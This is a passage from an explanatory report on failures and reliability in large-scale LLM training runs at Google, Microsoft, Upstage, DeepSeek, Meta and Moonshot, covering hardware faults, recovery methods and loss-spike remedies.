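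### Finding a faulty chip by repeating a step

Google isolated these errors with deterministic replay, which means repeating a calculation on a system set up to give the same output every time. Ordinary training software doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because chips round their results, so a total can depend on the order of additions. In the FP16 format of the earlier example, 2,048 + 1 + 1 comes to 2,048 if the chip adds from left to right, but to 2,050 if it adds the two ones first. Meta's server test was also deterministic, but it was a separate small job, whereas Google made its whole training system deterministic.

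For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google automated the search:

1. If a step's measurements look suspicious, the system repeats that step immediately.
2. It compares checksums from each chip at intermediate points in the two attempts. A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger set of results, and it almost always changes if any of those results does.
3. The mismatches lead back to the faulty chip, and the system removes it from the job.

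On earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps. Google says the new method identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes of its first intermittent errors.

The system repeated about 0.25% of steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption. About one in every 6,700 steps was therefore corrupt. Google hasn't published how long its steps took, but if they took 20 seconds, as in Meta's largest tests, the run would have had a corrupt step about every day and a half. Any increase in frequency since the first Gemini could come from more chips, a different chip or better detection. Most alarms were false, but checking each one took only one repeated step, whereas OpenAI's staff had to investigate many of their alarms by hand.

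This method can miss two kinds of error. A permanently damaged part can make the same mistake both times, so the results match. An error of ordinary size may never look suspicious enough to trigger a repeat.

Google's later chip, Ironwood, reduces both. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that repeats randomly chosen calculations when parts of the chip would otherwise be idle, without waiting for a suspicious result. It repeats each calculation on a neighbouring part of the chip, which is unlikely to have the same defect. Jouppi and colleagues report that the circuit has found defective chips that passed every other check. It covers only one kind of calculation, and the units for multiplying matrices have a separate self-test.

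### Continuing with fewer chips

Google trained the Gemini 2.5 family on a newer chip, TPU v5p, using several groups of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centres. Training was still synchronous, and hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour.

When a failure occurs, the new software drops the affected slice, a block of chips within a group, and continues training on the others. The switch takes tens of seconds, and training then runs at about 97% of full speed until the slice is ready to return. Without the software, each failure would have stopped the run for ten minutes or more while it waited for healthy machines.

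Google reports that its chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining 6.6% went on changing the set of working slices, and the other half on rare cases where the change did not work. The changes took about two minutes of every hour. If each failure led to one 30-second change, there were about four failures an hour, which fits Google's description. If each failure had instead stopped the run for ten minutes, only 20 minutes of every hour, or 33%, would have been left for training.

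Jouppi and colleagues present Gemini 2.5's 93% as a similar measure to the first Gemini's 97%, but the older figure includes only useful new steps. About 4.5% of the steps computed in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or returns to an earlier point, made while engineers were debugging the model. Excluding them lowers the Gemini 2.5 figure to 93.4% × 95.5%, or about 89%.

| | Gemini Ultra | Gemini 2.5 |
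|---|---|---|
| Chip | TPU v4 | TPU v5p |
| Chips per group | 4,096 | 8,960 |
| Response to a failure | recover from an intact copy in memory | continue with fewer chips |
| Time spent computing | not given | 93.4% |
| Time spent on useful new steps | 97% | about 89% (calculated) |

Google therefore got much better at recovering from failures, but a smaller share of its time went into new training. Part of the decline came not from hardware but from debugging the model, which took about 4.2% of the run, almost two thirds as much as the time lost to failures. Google also claims considerable progress in making training stable, but gives no count of loss spikes to compare with PaLM's.

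These figures don't show whether Google's engineers learned to prevent failures or only to recover from them, because the company hasn't published how many failures these runs had or how many chips they used.

### Experience or equipment?

Google had an advantage that OpenAI and Meta lacked. Jouppi and colleagues write that the basic design of its training chips hardly changed between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025, while the largest group of chips grew from 256 to 9,216. The programming language changed, but Google kept the same compiler, the software that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip. The researchers say engineers can easily reuse software and model settings from one generation on the next. Engineers can also tune models for a new chip before its release, because Google designs both.

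Some of Google's reliability comes from its equipment. Since TPU v4, optical switches have connected blocks of 64 chips. If a machine fails, the switches can replace its block with a spare from elsewhere in the group. Each ordinary computer controls four TPUs, so a job on 2,048 chips depends on 512 computers. If each computer is available 99.9% of the time, all 512 are available at once only about 60% of the time. If each is available 99% of the time, that falls to less than 1%. Using spare blocks makes such a job practical without near-perfect machines, and it would help an inexperienced team too.

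The switches also let Google put a cluster into use gradually. With TPU v3, Google couldn't use a group of 1,024 chips until every chip and cable was installed and tested. In the later design, each block of 64 chips can start work on its own, so engineers can find some faults before the whole cluster is ready.

Continuity could explain why Google lost little of its earlier skill, since its staff had fewer unfamiliar parts to learn, but it explains the gains less well. Google attributes both gains, the use of copies in memory and the ability to continue with fewer chips, to software changes. Someone had to recognise each problem and write a solution, and the ability to continue with fewer chips came on a chip that Google had not used for an earlier Gemini family.

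But Google says its two main improvements for Gemini 2.5 were relatively simple to build because one central program controls the whole run, an approach it had described in 2022. The company had put part of its experience into that program, and it put more into Ironwood when it built repeated calculations into the chip. An engineer who left for a lab with different equipment would have to work without the program and the chip.

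Jouppi and colleagues are also promoting their own product when they praise its stability, and they don't measure how much engineering time it saved. A better test would be to move Google's team to another company's chips, or to give a new team Google's system, and compare failure rates at the same scale.

### Gemini 2 and token dropping

Reliable training did not always produce a model that satisfied Google's staff. In late 2024, around the time of the Orion reports, unnamed employees told reporters that the next version of Gemini was improving more slowly than expected, despite more data and computing power. That version was due in December, which matches the release date of Gemini 2.0. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Google was also disappointed with pretraining on synthetic data, which is computer-generated training data.

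Later test scores don't settle whether those employees were right about pretraining. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 30.5% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. But Google had taught the newer model to reason before answering, which can raise such scores even without better pretraining. *Gemini 2.5* claims a considerable improvement straight out of pretraining but doesn't give either model's loss.

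The one specific claim about what went wrong is an unnamed person's account, repeated in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, that token dropping was "apparently" an issue with Gemini 2 Pro.

Token dropping keeps the experts in a mixture-of-experts model from being overloaded. Suppose an expert has room for 100 tokens, but the router sends it 130. The expert processes the 100 with the highest scores and skips the other 30, which continue through the model without that expert's output. This keeps the work predictable, so the other chips don't have to wait for a busy one.

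But a later token can displace an earlier one. Suppose "bank", near the start of a sentence, is in 100th place. If a later word were replaced by one that scored higher than "bank" for the same expert, "bank" would fall to 101st place and lose its expert. How the model processes "bank" would then depend on text that comes after it. Expert-choice routing has the same flaw.

Token dropping should usually do less damage, because tokens are dropped only when an expert is full. Engineers can also raise each expert's limit, which reduces speed somewhat, or assign places in text order, so that a later word can't displace an earlier one in the same passage. A small model would have the same flaw if its experts were equally crowded, so this would be a design mistake rather than an effect of size.

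Google hasn't confirmed the story, which comes from the same post as the unconfirmed claim about GPT-4's arithmetic. Even if Gemini 2 Pro did drop tokens, nobody has published an estimate of how much that hurt the model. That is too little evidence to attribute the slow improvement that employees reported in 2024 to dropped tokens.

### The shelving of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google did better with Gemini 3, released in November 2025. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, says it was well received and that many saw it as a turning point in Google's efforts to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google announced its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed the date. In August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026), the company declined to discuss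 what would happen to the model but said it was training Gemini 4. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that Google would not release 3.5 Pro.

Google has given no public reason. The most informative account comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that Google had discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models (cited in Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). An investor lawsuit also alleges "disappointing training", in the words of Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, but the allegation has not been proven.

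The *Journal* reported the result but not its cause. A candidate can fall short of the required improvement because of its pretraining, its later training or its data, or because the model it has to beat has improved. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, so the standard for 3.5 Pro was rising. None of these reports mentions a failed cluster or an interrupted run.

According to the *Journal*'s sources, Flash advances more easily because changing a smaller model takes less computing power, so several teams can try different ideas at once, while each change to a Pro model uses more of a limited supply. A lab therefore gets many more attempts to learn from at the smaller size. Mistakes at the larger size are also expensive. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that training runs for a model like 3.5 Pro can cost as much as $400 million, though Google has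 not disclosed what it spent.

On the day Google confirmed the cancellation, it announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it described as larger than its earlier Pro models, so the decision doesn't show that Google had reached the largest size it could train. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's documentation, thezvi notes that Google trained the model on TPUs with the same central control software as before, and considers it a substantial advance for the company. Business Standard reported that some Google employees were less impressed with the model's coding before the launch, but the company denied that the model underperformed.

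The evidence that Google's operating skill carried over is stronger than the evidence for any account of what went wrong with its models. Google has published its own measurements of recovery and repeated steps, while the accounts of weak models come from unnamed people and a rumour. Google has not given separate operating figures for Gemini 2 Pro or 3.5 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether those models had poor designs but smooth training runs, or whether the runs went less well than the ones Google chose to describe.

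## New kinds of chip at a familiar size: SIGMA, Solar Open and DeepSeek

Google kept much the same chip design as its training runs grew, but most labs buy newer chips when they build a larger cluster. If failures then rise, those labs can't easily tell whether the larger size or the new hardware caused them. If new hardware fails often at first, as OpenAI's chief system architect said, some of those failures would have happened at the old size too.

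Microsoft and a group of companies in South Korea have published measurements from clusters of a familiar size that used new kinds of chip. Microsoft used about 2,000 chips and the Korean group about 500, far fewer than Meta. DeepSeek's reported attempt to train on Huawei's chips is a third case, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Microsoft's early-life accelerators

*SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, covers five months on a cluster of 1,688 to 2,144 "early-life" accelerators. These are AI chips so new that their software and fault reports are still changing. Microsoft doesn't name the manufacturer.

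During the initial deployment, a cluster of just over 1,600 chips averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. With eight chips to a server, that is about 28 per 1,000 servers a day, or seven times the rate for Llama 3, whose cluster was ten times as large. The comparison is rough because Microsoft counted disruptions to the whole system, while Meta counted interruptions to one job.

Half of the jobs on more than 1,440 chips failed within 2.67 hours. Many failed in the first 5 to 20 minutes, while they were still loading data or a checkpoint, so some servers were probably faulty before the jobs began.

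The faults were also hard to recognise. On an established platform, a failing chip usually reports an error code that engineers know. The new chips often gave vague system errors or hung, and each hardware or software upgrade could introduce undocumented faults. Alarms designed for older platforms frequently missed them. In March 2025, Microsoft took an average of 27 hours to detect a faulty server.

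Microsoft responded with software that tests each server before assigning it to a job. While the job runs, the software compares the servers with each other. They all do the same kind of work, so a server may be faulty if its measurements differ from the others' or from its own earlier ones.

When a fault is unfamiliar, a language model proposes a cause, writes code to check it against the measurements, and tries again until it identifies one server as the likely source. The platform then removes that server and checks whether the job recovers. Another program turns the incident into a detection rule, tests the rule on old data and adds it to a library. If the hardware is broken, the platform sends a repair request directly to Microsoft's cloud division, which staff used to handle by hand over several days.

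| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest large job before a failure | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| Average time to resume a failed job | 2.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Average time to detect and replace a faulty server | 56 hours | 5 hours |
| Hardware failures resolved without staff | 43% | 98% |
| Share of chips available | 86% | 98% |
| Share of chip time in effective use | 12% | 94% |

The replacement times assume that a spare server is available immediately. The paper's overview gives higher figures, 116 and 12 hours, but the improvement is again about tenfold.

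Microsoft claims that effective use rose 7.9-fold, from 12% to 94%. Most of the increase came between March and April, when the figure reached 85%. Since 86% of the chips were already available in March, the low starting figure was probably due more to the new platform having little work to run than to broken hardware.

The longest job lasted more than three times as long in July as in March, but the length of the longest job depends heavily on luck. If failures come at random, the longest gap between them in a month of almost continuous training is usually about four times the average gap. An 80-hour maximum would then imply a failure about every 19 hours, or 5 per 1,000 servers a day. The true figure could easily be 3 or 8. Either would be far below the original 28 and close to Llama 3's 3.8, so the extra failures associated with new chips may have largely disappeared within five months.

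Some of the improvement would have been possible on any chip. In March, staff restarted every failed job by hand, which would be slow on any hardware. But the library of detection rules contains knowledge specific to this chip, and Microsoft could use it on a larger cluster of the same type.

### Correct outputs, wrong gradients

New chips can also produce wrong numbers because their software is immature. Over four months, Microsoft found errors in several basic operations, including matrix multiplication and the calculation of gradients in attention.

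To catch such errors, the engineers gave each component of the model the same inputs on the new chips and on an established platform. They compared the results after ten training steps, using a score that is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, and treated anything below 0.99 as abnormal. The attention component's outputs scored 0.9998, but its parameters scored 0.16, so a test of the outputs alone would have missed the problem. Some other mismatches arose only because the two platforms used different random-number generators.

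The most expensive failures had other causes. *SIGMA* lists three selected examples:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training time wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the attention software | 4 days | 0.03 days |
| Poor choice of two model settings | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Poor starting values for some parameters | 14 days | 15 days |

Only the first came from the software for the new chips; the other two were design mistakes. With one such mistake, the loss diverged after 25,000 steps, although smaller models did not have the problem. The new hardware still slowed diagnosis, because engineers first had to work out whether to suspect the chips or the model.

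With the tests in place, Microsoft trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips for 75 days and had one stability problem. The engineers noticed it at step 6,000 because the parameters in the middle layers were unusually small, and corrected it by changing how the model balanced work between its experts. They also traced uneven speed to old files left in memory and to Python's automatic memory clean-up, which ran at different times on different machines. Either problem could slow a job on any chip, and fixing both raised average speed from 85% to 98% of the peak.

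### Solar Open on new NVIDIA chips

A new generation of chip from a familiar manufacturer is a milder change. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage trained a model with 102 billion parameters on 60 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, soon after the chip's release.

Some of the necessary software did not yet support the chip. Triton did not work with the latest version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, so Upstage patched Triton by hand. Part of the attention code prevented the compiler from speeding up the model, and gradients became unstable when one operation handled too many tokens at once. PyTorch's developers later fixed the compilation and gradient problems, so a team that started a few months after Upstage could have avoided them.

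Throughput also fell as the job grew, from 5,500 tokens per second on 16 servers to 4,267 on 60. These figures must be per GPU, because the whole job would otherwise have taken more than a century. The 60 servers therefore processed tokens only 2.9 times as fast as the 16, despite being 3.75 times as many.

Exchanging gradients among all the servers caused the drop in throughput. Upstage divided the servers into six groups of ten, each with its own full copy of the model, which kept most of the communication inside a group. Throughput recovered to 5,400.

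Faster chips can make this kind of slowdown worse. If the chips calculate for 8 seconds in each step and wait 2 seconds for the network, they wait 20% of the time. With chips twice as fast on the same network, calculation takes 4 seconds and the chips wait 33% of the time. But new chips don't always lose speed when a job grows. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports that the speed of each GPU differed by only about 1% between runs on 4 and 16 B300s, which are even newer chips. That test was much easier, because it used at most two servers and only trained an existing model further.

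Upstage published the gain from each change it made at 60 servers. The last column is a judgement based on its descriptions.

| Change | Reported gain | Throughput afterwards | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point on B200 | | 4,000 | |
| Skip steps meant for expert parallelism, which Upstage didn't use | 14.5% | 4,800 | General software, perhaps worse on new chips |
| Divide the servers into groups | 26.5% | 5,400 | Size |
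| Stop using unnecessarily precise numbers after the router | 13.7% | 6,167 | Coding mistake |
| Improve part of the attention calculation | 3.3% | 6,200 | Ordinary tuning |
| Update PyTorch, allowing compilation and more 8-bit arithmetic | 11.3% | 6,900 | New chip |
| Limit the tokens in one operation | 5.8% | 7,200 | Probably the new chip |

Training on 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken 119 days at 4,000 tokens per second, but takes 66 days at 7,200, within the three months Upstage had planned.

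The percentages don't match the throughput column. For example, the rise from 4,800 to 5,400 is listed as 26.5% but is actually 12.5%, probably because Upstage measured it from the earlier figure of 4,267. The fix for size accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement by the throughput column and about a third by the percentages. Fixes for the new chip account for between a quarter and just over half, depending on which column is used and whether the first change counts as one of them.

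Upstage had reached 3,200 tokens per second on NVIDIA's older H200. But some of these fixes would have sped up the H200 too, so the figures don't show how much the new chip itself contributed.

Storage caused the largest delay. The job took more than 8 hours to start because every worker tried to load the complete dataset. *From Detection to Recovery*, Lablup's study of this cluster, found that the 60 servers together sent so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files, even though the traffic to each server looked normal. Upstage changed the software so that each worker loaded only its own files. Together with further changes to the storage, this cut the start time to about 8 minutes. The problem came from the size of the run, so it would have occurred with older chips too.

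### Failures and recoveries on 504 GPUs

The Korean cluster had 63 servers, including three spares. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. By another count, 23 training sessions ended abnormally in 1,294 hours. That is one every 56 hours, or about 7 per 1,000 servers per day for the 60 servers in use.

Both rates are higher than Meta's 3.8 for Llama 3 and 2.3 for its later job. But with only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8, so the new chips may have been at least as reliable as Llama 3's. The Korean companies also had less experience than Meta with large jobs, and the counts cover different kinds of events.

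Five of the 17 failures were in NVLink, the connection between GPUs inside a server. In a study of ByteDance's clusters that Lablup cites, NVLink caused 1.7% of failures. The B200's new version of NVLink may explain the difference. But five failures is a small sample, and the two companies detected faults in different ways.

Recovery was slow for such a small cluster. A session typically needed 31 minutes to load its checkpoint and data. For most of the run, the job saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, although the square-root rule gives an interval of 45 minutes. An abnormal ending therefore wasted almost an hour of training on average.

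When automatic restarts succeeded, the median outage was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery. Lablup reports that a third of the automatic restart sequences succeeded, compared with an eighth of manual starts. But the 12 sequences took 61 retries to produce four recoveries, so a single retry was less likely to work than a manual start. One sequence failed 30 times in a row. In other cases, servers could not rejoin the cluster for hours because nobody had renewed the licences for replaced GPUs, a problem unrelated to the chip's design.

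A cluster that fails every 56 hours can tolerate an outage of two or three hours. Llama 3's cluster failed about every three hours, so similar outages would have left almost no time for training. Running 60 servers therefore gave these companies little reason to develop the fast recovery that a larger job needs.

### DeepSeek's attempt with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek had the most serious reported failure on unfamiliar hardware. Citing three unnamed sources, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model. According to the passage quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training its next model, R2, on Ascend chips, and then used NVIDIA's chips for training and Huawei's for inference (running the finished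 model).

Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that outside analysts considered the Ascend chips less stable than NVIDIA's and slower at exchanging data. It also cites Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who told the *Financial Times* that people consider Huawei's software inferior. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports the same story, but these accounts largely repeat one another, so they are not independent confirmations.

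An earlier report gave different reasons for the delay. In June, The Information's sources blamed a shortage of NVIDIA's H20 chips, caused by US export restrictions, and said DeepSeek's chief executive was dissatisfied with R2's performance (relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025)). Both reports could be right, because a company short of NVIDIA chips has more reason to try Huawei's, and a failed attempt would add to the delay.

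The same chips could plausibly run a model but not train one. When a server answering users' questions fails, the others can keep working, whereas synchronous training needs every server. Training also depends on correct gradients, and Microsoft's tests found an attention component whose outputs were almost perfect but whose parameters were badly wrong. Nobody has confirmed that DeepSeek had this problem. The number of Ascend chips in its attempt is also unknown, so the run may not have been a familiar size.

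### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was much smaller and was trained on less than half as many tokens, 14.8 trillion.

DeepSeek tested its method for spreading experts over many chips on both NVIDIA and Huawei hardware, and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. The tests show that DeepSeek had software for this part of the model working on Huawei's chips, but not that it used those chips for pretraining. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, Huawei said its full range of large Ascend systems supported V4, which is also a claim about compatibility.

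Later work shows that at least one small training job was stable on Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, on 128 Ascend chips. The job completed 800 steps without skipping any or producing an invalid number. It processed at most 840 million tokens, about 1/38,000 of the 32 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain the model, so it is weak evidence of how stable a run of months on thousands of chips would be.

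DeepSeek's reported stability problem came from the model itself. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), technical notes on DeepSeek's report, explains that a few unusually large values appeared in the expert layers. The router amplified them, which led to larger values and then loss spikes.

DeepSeek used two remedies. One limits certain values inside the model to between −10 and 10, according to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*, a reposted article. The other chooses experts with an older version of the parameters, so that a sudden outlier can't immediately change where tokens go. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 says about training platforms* explains that this remedy starts only after a detector finds a spike and the run returns to an earlier checkpoint. It adds about 20% overhead to training while it is active.

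DeepSeek also changed the design to prevent another kind of instability. A model normally carries information from layer to layer in a single stream. DeepSeek wanted several parallel streams, but found that training often became unstable when many layers mixed them freely. If each of 61 layers enlarged the signal by 10%, for instance, the signal would grow more than 300-fold.

The solution was to mix the streams with tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1. With two streams carrying the values 10 and 2, one such table gives

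0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can never produce a value above 10, however many layers the model has.

These instabilities are mathematical and can occur on any make of chip. BestHub attributes the 484 days between V3 and V4 to instability, but a shortage of chips or the failed attempt with Huawei could also have caused part of the delay.

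### How much of the trouble is new equipment?

New equipment can cause as much trouble as a larger cluster. Meta's reported failure rate per server almost tripled on its largest cluster, but Microsoft's early rate, on a far smaller cluster, was seven times Llama 3's. Newer or less settled hardware could therefore explain all of Meta's increase, although there is no evidence that it did.

The type of new equipment matters a great deal. The Korean cluster's failure rate was between 1.3 and 3 times Meta's, depending on which figures are compared, and its new chips ran mostly on software that engineers already knew. Microsoft's chips produced more errors, including unfamiliar ones. If the press report is correct, DeepSeek could not finish training.

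Size also caused trouble, including Upstage's slow gradient exchange and storage delay. Poor design was another problem, and in Microsoft's selected examples it wasted far more training time than the new chips' software did.

Even with perfect records, there would be no single way to divide the extra failures between size and new chips, because the number of servers and the failure rate per server multiply. If a lab with 1,000 servers and 2 failures a day moves to 3,000 servers with new chips that fail three times as often, it will have 18 failures a day. Size alone would have added 4, and so would the new chips alone. The other 8 occur only because both changed. Size therefore accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the 16 extra failures, depending on how one counts those 8.

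The records are also far from perfect, because none of these teams ran the same job on old and new chips at two sizes, and each had different software, experience and ways of counting failures.

A later run on the B200 could separate the effects of immature software from those of newly installed parts. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on up to 512 of these GPUs in Munich between March and May 2026. By then, developers had fixed much of the software that troubled Upstage, but the cluster had opened only in February. If its servers failed about as often as the Korean ones, the new parts would be the more likely cause.

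## Late entrants on established chips: OPT, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, ByteDance and xAI

New chips can cause trouble even at a scale that other labs have mastered. Labs that reach a scale late can use chips and methods that others already understand, but if first-hand experience were decisive, they would still struggle. Meta did struggle in 2021, when it tried to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. Chinese labs that trained larger models a few years later reported much smoother runs, although labs seldom publish runs that go badly.

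### Meta's copy of GPT-3

In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of the same size, to match it. Meta largely followed GPT-3's published design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability, and followed Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public training software, for the parameters' starting values. Meta had already released a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but its largest dense model had only 13 billion.

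Meta's OPT training run used 992 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the chipmaker's latest generation at the time, in 124 servers. In two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and Meta replaced more than 100 servers. For each manual restart, staff paused the run to look for faulty servers. Zhang and colleagues estimated at least 70 automatic restarts by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of servers replaced, as if each restart had removed one server. Deng and colleagues cite 105 restarts at Meta, which is probably the sum of the manual and automatic restarts.

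According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The run restarted 105 times in those 63 days, or about 13 times a day per 1,000 servers. The figure of 23 given earlier covers only two weeks. The 63-day rate is still three and a half times Llama 3's.

Lockwood estimates that the job was running for 52% to 59% of the time. At the speed Meta reported, the calculations would have taken just over a month without a break. The remaining time averages five to seven hours per restart, compared with less than 17 minutes for Llama 3. The comparison is rough because Meta reported its best speed rather than its average, and because some of the time was spent repeating work after the model itself became unstable.

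That instability was divergence, in which the loss rises and does not come back down. Zhang and colleagues found a warning sign in the scale factor that the software used to preserve small gradients. Meta stored the model's parameters in FP16, whose smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 would become zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by the scale factor, which enlarges every gradient equally, and later divides the gradients by the same factor. With a factor of 1,024, that gradient becomes about 0.00001, which FP16 can represent. If a gradient exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504, the software skips the step and lowers the factor. When OPT's loss diverged, the factor collapsed towards zero and the values in the model's last layer rose sharply.

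Meta's engineers went back to a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1, lowered the learning rate and continued. The formula for PaLM's loss spikes may explain why this can work. A step is unstable when the learning rate times the curvature is above 2, so lowering the rate can make the same point stable.

They also made other changes in the middle of the run:

- They tightened the limit on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, which helped.
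- They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.
- They reset the scale factor, which cured some divergences but not all.
- They installed a newer version of Megatron, which made training faster and kept the model's internal values smaller.

Meta's choice of learning rate may have contributed. The peak rate generally fell as its models grew, from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00008 for the one with 66 billion parameters, but it rose to 0.00012 for OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues don't blame this choice, though they did have to reduce the learning rate.

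Meta's copy of GPT-3 roughly matched the original on ten test tasks and did worse on three. Meta therefore reached its goal by following a published design, but that design did not cover how to keep the run going. Meta also released the full logbook and said in *OPT-175B large language model applications* that it hoped newcomers would benefit. The forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* describes the logbook as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

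Two later open projects had milder hardware trouble, on smaller clusters. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week while training a model with 176 billion parameters, compared with about 12 restarts a week for OPT. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve. One problem a week would be 2.4 per 1,000 servers a day, about the same as Meta's rate on 32,000 GPUs.

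### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens without any "irrecoverable loss spikes" or rollbacks to an earlier point. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, or about 54 days.

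The word "irrecoverable" allows for spikes that subsided by themselves, and the claim is about the model's stability, so chips may still have failed. At Llama 3's failure rate, 256 servers would have a failure about once a day. Even if the lab lost an hour of training to each one, effective training time would be about 96%, so a lab with a cluster of this size can recover slowly without losing much training time.

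V3 was also a modest run for its time. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a twelfth as many as Llama 3 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier.

DeepSeek had already tested V3's attention mechanism and type of expert layer in V2, but it also added new features to V3. One was 8-bit training, which DeepSeek says nobody had validated on such a large model before. Another was a way to spread tokens evenly among the experts. The usual method adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's scores when it chooses where to send a token. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

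Suppose four tokens prefer expert A to expert B, by 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. At each step A's bias falls by 0.01 and B's rises by 0.01, so each token's preference for A shrinks by 0.02. If the same four tokens appear at every step, the one with the smallest preference moves to B after six steps and the next after eleven. Each expert then has two tokens, and the biases stop changing. The bias affects only the choice of expert, and the original score still determines how much the expert's output counts.

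Expert choice, which SemiAnalysis believes damaged Behemoth, also balances the load, but it lets later words influence how earlier ones are treated. DeepSeek's biases depend on previous training steps, so they contain no information about later words in the passage. DeepSeek's researchers first published the method in 2024, before Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, but Meta may already have settled Behemoth's design when the method was published.

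The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and ablations. The figure would therefore leave out any expensive mistakes DeepSeek made while learning to train such a model.

### Kimi K2 and its optimizer

Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, made a stronger claim in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lab trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes. The paper credits a change to the optimizer.

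Most labs use an optimizer called AdamW. Moonshot had found that models trained with a newer one, Muon, learned substantially more from the same amount of text. But when its engineers used Muon to train larger models, some of the scores inside the attention mechanism grew uncontrollably.

Attention multiplies a token's query by the key of each token it can attend to, which gives a score for each. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. The shares depend on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%, and a 1% change in either score hardly alters them. If the scores are 1,000 and 1,005, the second token gets over 99% of the attention, but raising the first score by 1% adds 10 to it and gives the first token over 99% instead. When scores are this large, a tiny change in the parameters can completely change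 the model's output.

Moonshot's remedy, called QK-Clip, sets a limit of 100 on the scores. It works in three steps:

1. During normal training, the software records the highest score in each attention head. (A layer has many heads, which make their own separate comparisons.)
2. After the optimizer has updated the parameters, the software checks which heads exceeded the limit.
3. In those heads, it shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys.

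If the highest score was 400, for example, the scores need to be a quarter as large. Each score is a query times a key, so the software halves the parameters that produce the queries and those that produce the keys. Moonshot's attention mechanism shares part of the keys between heads, so the software leaves that part unchanged and shrinks the matching part of the queries more. Heads below the limit keep their parameters.

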